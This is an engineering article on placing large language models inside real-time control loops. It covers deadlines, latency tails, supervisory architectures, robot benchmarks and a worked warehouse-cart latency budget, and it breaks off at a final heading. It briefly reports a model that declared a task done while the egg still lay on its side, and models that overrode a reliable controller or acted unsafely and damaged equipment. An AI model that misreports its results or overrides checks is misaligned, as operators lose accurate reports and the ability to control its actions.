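# Large language models in real-time control loops: latency, reliability and testing before deployment

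## What a control loop demands and how a language model answers

A control loop repeatedly measures a process, decides what to do and acts. Such loops control the temperature of buildings, the speed of cars and the course of aircraft. The deciding step has nearly always been a short piece of deterministic code, which produces the same command whenever it gets the same measurement. Engineers can work out in advance how long this code takes to run. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can now take over the deciding step and handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule. However, it is much slower than the code it replaces, and neither its running time nor its answer is fixed in advance.

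Until recently, using language models in control loops was mostly a research curiosity. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that can steer a real robot arm by giving exact positions for the gripper, though Williams's *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) notes that it pauses for seconds before each movement. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% success over sixteen tasks on real two-armed robots, against 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Language models also drive a simulated humanoid in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). In the index behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), they hold the top two places, ahead of every model built specially for robots. Their speed is improving more slowly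 than their ability, however, and the same article puts the leader's time at about 30 minutes per completed task on the hardest real-robot tests.

### The loop and its clock

A heated house is the usual first example of a control loop, and Control Guru's *Components of a Control Loop* describes it in the same form as an industrial system. A sensor in the thermostat measures the air temperature. The controller compares the reading with the temperature the occupant has set and switches the furnace on or off. The furnace warms the house, which changes the next reading. In the terms defined in a University of Illinois lecture, the house is the plant (the thing under control), the furnace is the actuator, and the rule that turns readings into commands is the control law.

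Because each action changes the next measurement, the loop can correct for disturbances nobody anticipated. If somebody opens a window, the reading drops and the furnace runs longer. But feedback can also make a system unstable, as the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to Åström and Murray's control textbook, warns. Delay is a common cause. If the readings reach the controller ten minutes late, each decision is correct for the house as it was ten minutes earlier. The furnace keeps running for ten minutes after the house is warm enough and stays off for ten minutes after it has become too cold, so the temperature swings around the target.

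A robot arm runs the same loop much faster. Arms made by Franka report their state to a computer a thousand times a second and need a command back each time. The control period, the time from the start of one cycle to the start of the next, is therefore one millisecond. Franka's *Minimum system and network requirements* states that the network round trip, the computer's calculation and the robot's processing must together fit within that period. A command that takes longer is a deadline miss. The arm discards it and reuses the last torques it received or, if the commands describe a motion, extrapolates from the previous points. The arm stops after twenty misses in a row.

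A language model can also run in this kind of loop. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), a model trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes one cycle. The model receives a camera image and a question about what the robot should do next, and it returns eight numbers that encode where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one can of Coke. According to Williams, the largest version produced one to three commands a second. Several hundred periods of the Franka arm's interface would have passed between commands.

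The plant sets the deadlines in a control loop, however slow the computer is. In a 1994 overview of real-time computing, Ramanathan and Shin illustrate this with missile defence. The system must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. To meet that deadline, it has 0.2 seconds to identify the missile and, if an interceptor is needed, 5 seconds from detection to engage one. These limits in turn restrict how long each subtask can take.

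What happens after a miss matters as much as the deadline itself. Kay (2016), in *Introduction to Real-time Systems*, written for the developers of the robot software ROS 2, sorts systems by that consequence:

| Type | What a late answer means | Kay's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard real time | The system has failed | Aircraft autopilots, planetary rovers |
| Firm real time | The answer is worthless, but the system carries on | Robotic assembly lines, financial forecasting |
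| Soft real time | The answer still has some use and quality drops | Audio and video for entertainment |

The Franka arm fits more than one row. A single late command is useless but harmless, which makes the deadline firm, but twenty consecutive late commands are a failure. A later ROS 2 design proposal accordingly treats a real-time requirement as two choices: how often and how predictably the loop must update, and how it should react when it fails to do so.

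None of these definitions requires the system to be fast. Kay explicitly defines a real-time system by its guaranteed schedule rather than by low latency. A controller that always answers in 900 milliseconds meets a one-second deadline, but one that usually answers in 5 milliseconds and occasionally takes two seconds does not, however low its average response time.

### Designing for the worst case

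Jitter is variation in the time a step takes from cycle to cycle. An average can hide it, as a demonstration in ROS 2's *Understanding real-time programming* shows. The program balances a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod standing on its end that falls over if the controller stalls. The loop runs every millisecond, and each update may start at most 0.05 milliseconds late, or 5% of a period. In the sample run, updates started about 0.02 milliseconds late on average, which is within the limit, but the worst delay was 2.75 milliseconds, nearly three periods. The tutorial describes the average as "really good" and the maximum as unacceptable. It gives the ordinary Linux scheduler as the suspected cause, because that scheduler doesn't let a program interrupt other work whenever it needs to.

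In a control loop, prompt responses don't make up for late ones. A controller balancing an inverted pendulum can send 999 commands on time and still let it fall if the next one takes too long. For most other software, average response time is a sensible target. *Real Time*, a University of Manchester course page, points out that general-purpose computers rely on statistical tricks such as caching, which make typical requests fast but leave a few slow.

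Engineers look for the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of code can take on given hardware. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, describes finding an upper bound on this time as a necessary step in developing hard real-time systems. Even many test runs can miss the slowest path through the code, so analysts also reason from the program itself. They need a known maximum number of repetitions for every loop and a model of the processor, whose caches and speculative execution make the calculation hard. The resulting bound is usually higher than the true worst case, which is safe but wastes some capacity.

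The classic control law suits this treatment very well. A PID controller, one of the most common kinds, takes the error *e* (the target minus the measurement) and computes

command = K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e)

with three constants that an engineer has tuned. The first term pushes against the present error, the second removes any error that persists, and the third anticipates where the error is heading. That comes to a handful of multiplications and additions, the same number in every cycle. Programmers take care to keep the surrounding code equally predictable. Franka Robotics' *Troubleshooting* page tells users of the 1 kHz interface not to print a message in each cycle, pause the program or request new memory inside the loop, because any of these can use up the half millisecond available between reading the robot's state and writing a command.

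With code like this, an engineer can show at design time that the loop will meet its deadlines, as Ramanathan and Shin ask of a real-time system.

### A decision written one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole input, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities that take the added token into account. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer.

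Randomness can therefore change the content of the answer. Suppose a model controlling a vehicle is choosing a direction word and gives "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 10%. With the same input, it will send the vehicle right about one time in ten. The tokens that follow depend on the one drawn, so a single unlikely draw can also change the rest of the answer. Software can remove this deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable token, but identical inputs can still produce different outputs for other reasons.

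The same mechanism makes the running time random. Chen, Ye and Zhou (2025) note in *Adaptively Robust LLM Inference Optimization under Prediction Uncertainty* that the length of the input is known before the work starts, but the length of the output is unknown until it ends. Since the model generates tokens one after another, a longer answer takes longer. Inference latency, the time from sending the model its input to having a usable output, is therefore uncertain too. This is a serious problem for worst-case analysis, because the program contains a loop whose exit depends on a random draw.

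If the end token had the same probability *p* at every step, an answer would exceed *n* tokens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, half of all answers would stop within 14 tokens and 99 in 100 within 90. The 99th-percentile length would be six to seven times the median, and that ratio is nearly the same for any small *p*.

Real answers vary more in length than a constant *p* predicts. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated 100 answers to each. For the same prompt, the 1-in-100 longest answer was on average 10.8 times the length of the median one. The paper attributes this to variation in *p*. Some answers include stretches where stopping is very improbable, for instance between the opening and closing brackets of a block of structured data. The paper proves that if enough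 answers have a very low stopping rate, the chance of exceeding *n* tokens falls only about as fast as 1/*n*^α for some constant α. If 1 answer in 100 exceeds a certain length, then 1 in 10,000 would exceed twice that length with a constant *p*, compared with 1 in 400 with the slower decline and α equal to 2.

Those prompts were open-ended chat, and the paper's main experiments use Llama 3, an old family of models. A request for one speed and one route leaves much less room for a long answer, and a rigid format like RT-2's eight numbers leaves almost none, so the figure of 10.8 can't be assumed to hold for a robot. The mechanism still applies, especially to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because those tokens also take time. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found that input reading time generally has no long tail, but output length can. On a set of reasoning problems,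 some of the models' answers repeated themselves until they hit the system's limit.

The software can cut off every answer after, say, 50 tokens, which gives the computation a worst-case time if the time per token is also bounded. But an answer cut off partway may not contain a speed, so the loop can meet its deadline and still have no command to act on. A PID controller doesn't have this problem, because completing its calculation produces the command.

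Most of these defects resemble problems already studied in control theory. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat the model's latency as an ordinary delay, a failed or timed-out call as a lost network packet, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance acting on the plant. In their scheme, a fast controller runs at millisecond rates, and the model changes that controller's goals or limits every few seconds or minutes. The controller uses the last values it received until the model updates them. Even a new answer is slightly out of date, because the model computed it from measurements taken before it started work.

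### A warehouse cart

A hypothetical warehouse cart carries goods at 1.5 metres per second. Its sensors detect obstacles up to 4 metres ahead, and its brakes slow it at 1 m/s². Once a second, the cart's software sends a language model a description of the surroundings and asks for a route and a speed. Conventional motor code, running many times a second, turns the chosen speed into power at the wheels.

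The model's control period is one second, much longer than the robot arm's millisecond, but the cart covers 1.5 metres in that time. The cart calls the model 3,600 times in an hour of driving, so an answer as slow as the slowest 1 in 1,000 occurs about every 17 minutes. Engineers call the latency of these slowest calls the tail latency. The cart's designer would learn very little about it from a demonstration in which the model answered promptly twenty times in a row.

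The cart's deadline is hard if only the model can slow the cart, because a late answer with a pallet in the way means a collision. If simple code can brake without waiting for the model, the deadline is firm, because the same late answer just leaves the cart standing still for a few seconds.

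## Choosing which decisions to give the model

The warehouse cart's control system must set the route, the speed and the power to each wheel, and brake when something is in the way. A designer can have a language model plan the route without also giving it control of the brakes. Engineers connect models to machines in four main ways, which differ in how quickly the model must respond and how much anyone can prove about the result.

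With direct control, the model outputs the command itself, such as a motor torque or gripper position. With policy correction, a separately trained controller, called a policy in machine learning, proposes the next movements, and the language model accepts, edits or replaces them. With supervision, a conventional controller drives the machine while the model adjusts the controller's goals, limits or mode. With advance coding, the model writes the control program beforehand and is not used while the machine is running.

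| Placement | Time the model has to answer | What engineers can prove | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct control | One control period, unless the machine can stand still and wait | Almost nothing about the model's choices | Varied tasks with slow, simple movements |
| Policy correction | Until the approved movements run out, often under a second | Almost nothing, because both parts are learned | Tasks the policy mostly knows, with occasional surprises |
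| Supervision | Seconds to minutes | Stability of the fast controller, for the settings it accepts | Goals, limits, plans and changes of mode |
| Advance coding | No limit | Whatever they can prove about any other program | Jobs whose rules somebody can state beforehand |

Du and Chan classify methods by the guarantee that remains once a model is involved, and find that it weakens as the model moves closer to the fast loop. They put LLM4PLC, in which a model writes programs for industrial controllers, at the strong end because engineers can verify the programs before using them. RT-2 is at the weak end, with essentially no formal guarantee. SayCan, a robot planner, falls between them because it carries out a model's suggestion only if a second, learned component rates it as feasible for the robot.

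### A slow model above a fast controller

Supervision has the best-developed theory of any placement that keeps the model running. Du and Chan's two-speed scheme works as follows for a single machine.

At certain moments t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the language model's new settings take effect. The settings that start at tₖ are called θₖ, and they might include a target speed, a limit, a tuning constant or a mode. The model, written Λ, produces them from measurements *D* and from context *c*, such as the description of the task:

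θₖ = Λ(D, c)

Calls are at least one inference latency apart. If a call takes τ seconds, the settings that take effect at tₖ are based on measurements made at tₖ − τ.

Until the next settings arrive, θₖ doesn't change. The fast controller keeps measuring the state of the machine, *x*, and computes each command *u* from the latest measurement and the settings it already has:

u(t) = κ(x(t), θₖ)

Here κ is an ordinary control law, such as u = K·(θ − v) for the cart, where *v* is the measured wheel speed, θ the target speed and *K* a constant. Suppose the motor code applies this law 50 times a second and a call to the model takes 0.8 seconds. During the call, the code corrects the wheel speed 40 times, always towards the old target, and a cart at full speed travels 1.2 metres.

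To deal with wrong answers, Du and Chan split the settings into the ideal value and an error, θₖ = θ*ₖ + δₖ. They assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δₖ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

The probability of an error larger than ε is at most β(ε). If the command also changes smoothly with the settings, an error of size ‖δₖ‖ changes the command by at most *L*‖δₖ‖, for some constant *L*. In the cart, *L* is *K*, so a target speed that is 0.2 m/s too high raises the command by 0.2·K. Stability theory can then provide a bound on how far the machine strays, although Du and Chan call this argument "a design template, not a theorem".

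The template depends on two assumptions that a designer has to check. The first is smoothness, which a target speed satisfies but a choice between "forward" and "reverse" does not, because that choice can't be slightly wrong. The second is the function β, which can't be derived from physics, so somebody has to measure how often the model is badly wrong or write code that rejects extreme settings. That code still lets through errors within the permitted range, such as a speed of 1.5 m/s when a pallet is two metres ahead of the cart.

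The choice of settings also determines what happens during an outage. "Drive forward at 1.5 m/s" becomes dangerous within seconds if the model stops updating it, whereas "Go no faster than 1.5 m/s and stop one metre short of any obstacle" stays reasonable for much longer because the fast controller checks for obstacles itself.

Describing the system this way lets engineers reuse methods developed for machines that send their measurements and commands over unreliable networks. Du and Chan's full list of correspondences is:

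| Defect of the language model | Equivalent in a networked control system | Existing method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference latency | Delay in a sensor or actuator | Stability analysis that depends on the delay |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet, after which the last settings stay in force | Random models of packet loss |
| Settings written as tokens | Quantization, meaning rounding to a fixed set of values | Analysis of controllers with rounded signals |
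| Hallucination | Corrupted measurement that the system accepts, treated as a bounded disturbance | Analysis of robustness to disturbances |
| Calls at irregular times | Measurements triggered by events | Rules for when a new call is worthwhile |
| Rate limits and bandwidth | Limited communication | Scheduling |

Quantization is usually the mildest of these. A model that writes the cart's speed to one decimal place rounds it by at most 0.05 m/s. The row on irregular calls can help save money, since the cart could call the model when it finds an aisle blocked instead of once a second.

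Hallucination is the model failure least like a lost packet or a disturbance. The receiving software can detect a missing packet and hold the last value, but it can't distinguish a plausible wrong answer from a right one. Disturbance analysis also needs a limit on the size of the error, which a language model doesn't provide.

### How well models drive a machine directly

Researchers long thought language models unsuitable for direct control. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, lists their reasons: the models were too slow for real-world movement, poor at judging space and weak on cause and effect. Results published in July 2026 mostly agreed with them. At Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve language models on simulated robots through four interfaces:

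- In direct control, the model chose low-level actions such as forces or gripper movements at every step.
- In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that turned measurements into actions.
- In policy control, it gave high-level commands to a policy that others had trained.
- In reinforcement learning supervision, it designed the training of a new policy, which then ran without it.

The direct test on a robot arm used 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, with five attempts at each. After every movement the model received new images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. The best model completed about 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%) and the worst completed none, though newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often before failing.

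Much of the difficulty was in locating objects. When Berman and colleagues gave the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, a cursor it could place on the camera image to identify an object and get its distance, success on a ten-task subset rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made little difference.

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised direct-control results considerably. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 22.5% success over 2,100 trials on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated manipulation tasks. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3%. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9% through the same interface, so the gain came from the newer model.

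An average of 22.5% is still low, and Astra's results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to arrange digits into the largest number, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy, and never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59% of attempts. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. Astra reached 76% on a set of two-armed tasks but only 11.1% on tasks they designed around exact angles and combined turning and sliding movements. On real robots, it succeeded in 40% of trials.

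Direct control suits tasks that need memory but only simple movements much better. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra chose the points the gripper should move to and completed 737 of 800 simulated episodes (92.1%). A system that used Astra only as a planner above other components had a reported score of 79.1% on the same benchmark. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the 13-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of giving Astra direct control, but it is evidence against always limiting a model to planning.

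The newest results have the same pattern. In the November humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, setting an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Together, the models in the test put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The models first practised each task five times and could keep the notes and code they wrote, so the test mixes direct control with code written in advance.

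Even in "direct" control, the model rarely sets the motor currents. In the interface that Zhou and colleagues built, Astra specifies a movement of up to 20 centimetres and a turn of up to 90 degrees. A conventional controller then carries out the movement in steps of at most one centimetre, checks that the joints can make it, and reports how far the arm ended up from its target. In Du and Chan's terms, the target position is a setting, and a stable fast controller acts on it. An engineer could therefore prove that the arm will settle at the target, but not that the target is sensible or that the path to it is clear. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe actions damaged equipment in their tests on real robots.

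Direct control works badly when the model has to coordinate many joints in continuous motion, even if it has plenty of time to compute. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra specified the whole-body motion of a walking humanoid half a second at a time, and a separate fast controller made the robot follow it. The simulation paused while the model computed, which took about 40 seconds per call in the last attempt. Astra still failed to reach the goal in all five attempts, whereas a specialised motion generator using the same fast controller reached it in 13 seconds of simulated time. In another test, where a robot hand had to keep turning a cylinder, Astra kept the cylinder close to the target angle in 0.5% of steps, compared with 77% for a controller trained for the task.

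### Correcting a trained policy

Berman and colleagues paired their language models with MolmoAct, a trained VLA policy, on the same 40 kitchen tasks. MolmoAct proposed each action, and the language model could pass it on, change it or substitute its own. Every model did substantially better than it had under direct control, but substantially worse than MolmoAct working alone.

The models lost performance by interfering with MolmoAct, a controller that was usually right. Claude Mythos Preview, which was the best at direct control, did worse here than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

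The results were different on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 did better than MolmoAct on these tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of its attempts. These results are rough, with 36 attempts per model, but they make sense because correcting a policy can only help where the policy fails, and the model does harm if it can't distinguish those cases from the rest.

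The Galbot team repeated the comparison with GPT-6 Astra and a VLA called π0.5. Given a proposed action chunk (a short sequence of future movements), Astra could either let the first few steps run unchanged or replace them with its own correction.

| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra correcting π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten two-armed RoboDojo tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten one-armed tasks, no training on them | 36% | 98% | 92% |
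| Single household actions, covered in training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Combined household tasks, covered in training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Combined household tasks, not covered in training | 4% | 56% | 36% |
| Ten tasks with human-like hands (score out of 100) | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The 16% comes from published results, which the Galbot team adjusted to the same mix of tasks; the other figures are from their own runs. In the household tests, each percentage is based on only 25 episodes, so a difference of a few episodes may be chance. Still, the overall pattern is clear. Correction gave the best result on difficult movements for which the policy had relevant training. Where the policy had no such training, its proposals made Astra's results worse than when Astra worked alone.

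Averages also hide tasks where the policy sometimes succeeds alone but fails when combined with a language model. π0.5 alone set up a mug at a coffee machine in three of five attempts and washed lettuce in two of five, while Astra failed all ten attempts both on its own and with the policy's help. A team that already has a policy should therefore compare results task by task before adding a language model.

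Policy correction also doesn't reduce the number of calls much. In the household test, the median episode took 108 requests to Astra with the policy and 85 without it, because Astra had to review every proposal even when it changed nothing. In the tests with human-like hands, Astra could approve at most sixteen steps at a time, which is roughly half a second of movement at about thirty steps a second. A robot working in real time would have to get each answer within that half second or stand still until it arrived.

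### Code written in advance

Having the model write the control code in advance removes the model's latency and randomness from the loop. An engineer can read the resulting program, run it a million times against a simulation and calculate its worst-case execution time. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys how models help engineers to design controllers and write simulations, and describes the models as aids, "not as replacements".

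In Berman and colleagues' tests, Python controllers written by the best Claude models kept a four-legged robot upright for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test lasted. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers of similar quality, although both were far behind the Claude models when they had to command the motors directly. On simple control problems, nearly all models did better by writing a program than by training a policy with reinforcement learning.

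A test in October gave the opposite ranking. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several uses of GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a vendor of AI training data. In the harder of two tests, the robot had to pick a named object from among three and put it into the correct one of two containers. Under direct visual control, the robot succeeded in 90% of 20 fixed scenes. A program that Astra had written beforehand, using separate software to detect objects and plan paths, succeeded in 30%.

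With only 20 scenes, the success rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97% for 18 successes and from about 15 to 52% for 6. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real for this robot and these scenes. It is less certain to hold for other code, because Toropov tested only one pipeline, which took a couple of evenings to build, and attributes most of its errors to cases that nobody had anticipated. The program failed almost every time on clamps and other objects with unusual shapes.

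The program easily picked out the right object but had no rule for how to grip it. Formal verification would not have helped, because a proof covers only what is in the specification. Direct control could respond to the actual clamp on the table.

The flexibility of direct control cost about $5 per episode, so a thousand picks a day would cost about $5,000. Toropov also had to adjust for latency before Astra could run this way. In the easier test, Astra was restricted to reading a text description and selecting from a list of ready-made movements. It succeeded in only 25% of scenes, compared with 60% for the written program. Taking away the camera images and the freedom to choose movements outside the list seems to have removed most of what made direct control useful.

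These findings are consistent once we account for the kind of task. A balancing robot needs many quick corrections based on a few numbers, and the physics is well known, so a short program can control it. Objects on a table stay still while the model is working, but they come in more shapes than a programmer can list.

### The claim that direct connection always fails

*What Breaks When You Put an LLM Inside a Control Loop*, an essay on a personal website, argues that a language model wired between a sensor and an actuator "will break" with high probability. It gives three reasons, which newer results can help check, but no measurements.

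A model keeps no memory of its earlier decisions between calls, which is the essay's first reason, but ordinary software can send the history with each new measurement. Zhang and colleagues included all earlier text and the two most recent sets of images. Models could not have reached the 92% success rate on memory tasks using only the current input.

Its second reason, that a model can't tell when it is wrong, is better supported. Astra often corrects a movement after seeing the result, but the Galbot team also recorded a case in which it declared success while the egg it was supposed to stand upright was lying on its side. The result therefore needs a separate check.

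The essay also argues that a model has no concept of time. Software can write the elapsed time into the input, but the model still cannot react to an event that happens during its own call. This is a serious objection for a machine that keeps moving, but it matters much less for an arm that stops after every movement.

So the general claim is false, but a designer of a fast machine would still be right to act on it. The essay also predicts that such systems fail when they run for long periods. The successes above don't refute that, because episodes on the memory benchmark averaged fewer than ten calls each, while the warehouse cart makes 3,600 in an hour. Isola expects models to become competent at using robots in general, but still counts latency and reliability among the unsolved problems, especially where safety is critical.

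### Advice for industrial plants

In December 2025, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). OT is the equipment and software that controls physical systems such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. The guidance states that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

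This sentence applies only to safety decisions, not to every use of language models in control systems, and its wording ("almost certainly should not") is advice rather than law. The agencies define safety as physical safety, meaning protection of people and property from harm by the equipment. Shutting a valve before a tank bursts is a safety decision in this sense, but suggesting when to service a pump usually is not.

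For control that isn't a safety decision, the agencies recommend that operators limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and that every process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They also advise operators to consider, before buying any AI system, whether an established technology would already meet the need. The guidance places language models mainly in business networks, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and describes smaller predictive models as the usual choice nearer the machinery.

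Human approval is only useful if an operator has time to review the decision. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. An operator can review a new temperature target for a building that takes an hour to warm up, but can't review a balancing robot's next movement before the robot falls over.

The guidance was published nine months before GPT-6 Astra, so it could not take into account how well models would soon handle objects. Its advice on safety decisions still holds, because a 90% success rate that would be impressive for sorting objects would be disastrous for an emergency stop. Conventional code can also usually make the emergency decision from one or two measurements.

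### A decision rule

The cart's designer can ask the following questions about each decision separately, stopping at the first "yes".

1. Can an engineer write a rule that works from the available measurements, or could a wrong or late answer injure somebody? Keep deterministic code. If injury is possible and nobody can write an adequate rule, make the machine stop or call a person.
2. Could somebody state the rule, even though turning it into a program would take a lot of work? Let the model write the program, test it on awkward cases and leave the model out of the running system.
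3. Can a conventional controller run safely on old settings for longer than the slowest call, including a failed call and a retry? Let the model supervise it.
4. Does a trained policy already make some of the necessary movements? Compare the policy alone, the model alone and the combination on the same tasks, and add the model only where it improves the result.
5. Can the machine stop harmlessly between commands, and are mistakes cheap? Direct control is worth testing, provided that conventional code limits the size and speed of each movement.

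If every answer is "no", the decision isn't suitable for a language model.

For the cart, this leaves very little to the model. Code still handles braking and wheel power, as well as routine route planning, because a shortest-path program can do that from a map. The model could handle an aisle where somebody has left a ladder and a handwritten note asking carts to go around. The cart is already standing still, so the model can take several seconds to suggest a detour and a lower speed limit.

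## Working out the latency budget

Once the cart is moving again, its speed, brakes and sensors determine how long it can wait for an answer. A designer should calculate that time before looking at any model, because even the fastest may be too slow.

### How long the cart can wait

Suppose a pallet comes into view at the limit of the cart's sensors, 4 metres ahead. A vehicle moving at speed *v* and decelerating at *a* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so a cart moving at 1.5 m/s and decelerating at 1 m/s² needs 1.125 metres. The designer also wants half a metre to spare. The cart can travel another 4 − 1.125 − 0.5 = 2.375 metres, or 1.58 seconds at its current speed, before it has to brake.

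The model gets only part of that time. Detecting the pallet and applying the brakes take 0.35 seconds between them, which leaves 1.23. The software calls the model once a second, so if the pallet appears just after a call has gone out, up to a full second passes before the next one. About 0.23 seconds remain for the answer. In general,

time for the answer = (d − v²/2a − m)/v − t₀ − T

where *d* is the distance at which the sensors detect the obstacle, *m* the distance to spare, *t*₀ the sensing and braking delays and *T* the control period.

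In July 2026 Berman and colleagues put language models that answer without reasoning at 0.2 to 0.4 answers a second, or 2.5 to 5 seconds per answer. The software could call the model as soon as the pallet appears, which would restore the 1.23 seconds if no earlier call was still running, but that is still less than the 2.5 seconds the fastest answer takes. Obstacle stops must therefore stay in code.

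Driving more slowly helps more, because a slower cart needs less distance to stop and takes longer to cover the remaining distance. At 1 m/s the model would have 1.65 seconds, and at 0.5 m/s it would have 5.4 seconds, but trips at 0.5 m/s would take three times as long.

Junctions are easier, because the cart's map shows them well beyond the range of its sensors. If the software queries the model about which aisle to take when the junction is 12 metres away, the cart has (12 − 1.125 − 0.5)/1.5 = 6.9 seconds before it must start braking. Subtracting the 0.35 seconds leaves about 6.6. The one-second wait doesn't apply, because the software can make the call exactly at the 12-metre mark. A model may well answer in that time. If it doesn't, the cart stops at the junction and loses a little time.

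### Delay in a loop that corrects continuously

To keep the cart in the middle of an aisle, the controller corrects the steering continuously, so there is no single deadline for an answer. Too much delay makes the cart weave, just as late thermostat readings made the temperature of the house swing. Control engineers use a loop's crossover frequency and phase margin to calculate how much delay it can tolerate.

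When a small, regular wobble enters the loop, the controller reacts to it and the machine reacts to the controller, so the wobble comes back later, usually at a different size. In a typical loop, slow wobbles come back larger and fast ones smaller. The crossover frequency, ω, is the frequency at which a wobble comes back the same size.

The controller's reaction is supposed to oppose the wobble, but if it arrives late enough, it pushes in the same direction and keeps the wobble going. The phase margin, φ, is the extra lag that would cause this at the crossover frequency, expressed as an angle where a full cycle is 360° (2π radians).

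A delay of *t* seconds makes a wobble of frequency ω lag by ω·t radians. The loop reaches its limit when this lag uses up the whole phase margin, so the longest delay it can take, called the delay margin, is

delay margin = φ/ω

with φ in radians. Take a loop with a phase margin of 60°, which is 1.05 radians, and a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second. Its delay margin is 1.05/2, or about 0.52 seconds. As a check, one cycle at that frequency lasts 3.14 seconds, and 60° is a sixth of a cycle.

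The crossover frequency roughly measures how quickly a loop corrects errors, so a faster loop tolerates less delay. In the simplest case, the controller reduces an error *x* at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = −K·x. The crossover frequency is then *K*, the phase margin is 90° and the delay margin is 1.57/K seconds. Doubling *K* makes the loop respond twice as fast but halves the delay margin. A heating loop for a large building can have a crossover frequency of 0.001 radians per second, and with a 60° phase margin it would tolerate a delay of about 17 minutes.

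Model calls can't use up the whole delay margin. A loop whose delay equals the margin oscillates indefinitely, so a sensible design keeps the delay well below it. Holding each command until the next one arrives also adds an effective delay of about half a control period. If the software starts each call as soon as the previous one ends, the total delay is about one and a half times the length of a call. With a margin of 0.52 seconds, calls would have to finish within about 0.35 seconds, even before allowing for delays in the sensors and motors.

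The formula also assumes a constant delay. A varying delay can make a loop unstable even if the delay never exceeds the calculated margin, so a designer should use the longest expected delay, plus some headroom, instead of the average.

### Where the time goes in one call

With the plant's budget known, the designer can compare it with the time a call takes:

inference latency = network + queueing + reading the input + (number of tokens × time per token) + parsing

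| Stage | What happens | What makes it longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Measurements travel to the model and the answer travels back | Distance, weak wireless signals, lost packets |
| Queueing | The request waits for the server to start on it | Other users' requests |
| Reading the input | The model processes the prompt and any images | Long histories, extra camera views |
| Generating tokens | The model writes its reasoning and its answer | Long reasoning, wordy formats, a busy server |
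| Parsing | Software extracts the command and checks its form | Invalid answers that require another call |

Generation usually takes longest, even for very short answers. In *Beyond LLM Serving*, Jung, Moon and colleagues (2027) timed each stage for OpenVLA, a model that describes each robot movement in seven tokens. One movement took 210 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. Encoding the camera image took 16 milliseconds, and reading the input, which also produces the first output token, took 44. Generating the other six tokens took 141 milliseconds, and preparation and other work took the remaining 9.

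Reading the input therefore took about as long as writing two tokens. The model processes all the input tokens together but needs a separate pass for each output token, and the speed of the card's memory limits every pass. At 23 milliseconds per token, 400 tokens of reasoning would add more than nine seconds. Designers who want a faster answer should usually shorten the output before they shorten the prompt.

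Measured latency also depends on when the clock starts. In simulated laboratory decisions with hard deadlines, *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) timed the model both from when the software sent the request and from when the measurement became available. The second timing also covers preparing the request and waiting for permission to send it. The cart's designer needs this timing because the cart keeps moving while the software assembles the prompt.

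### Why the average hides late calls

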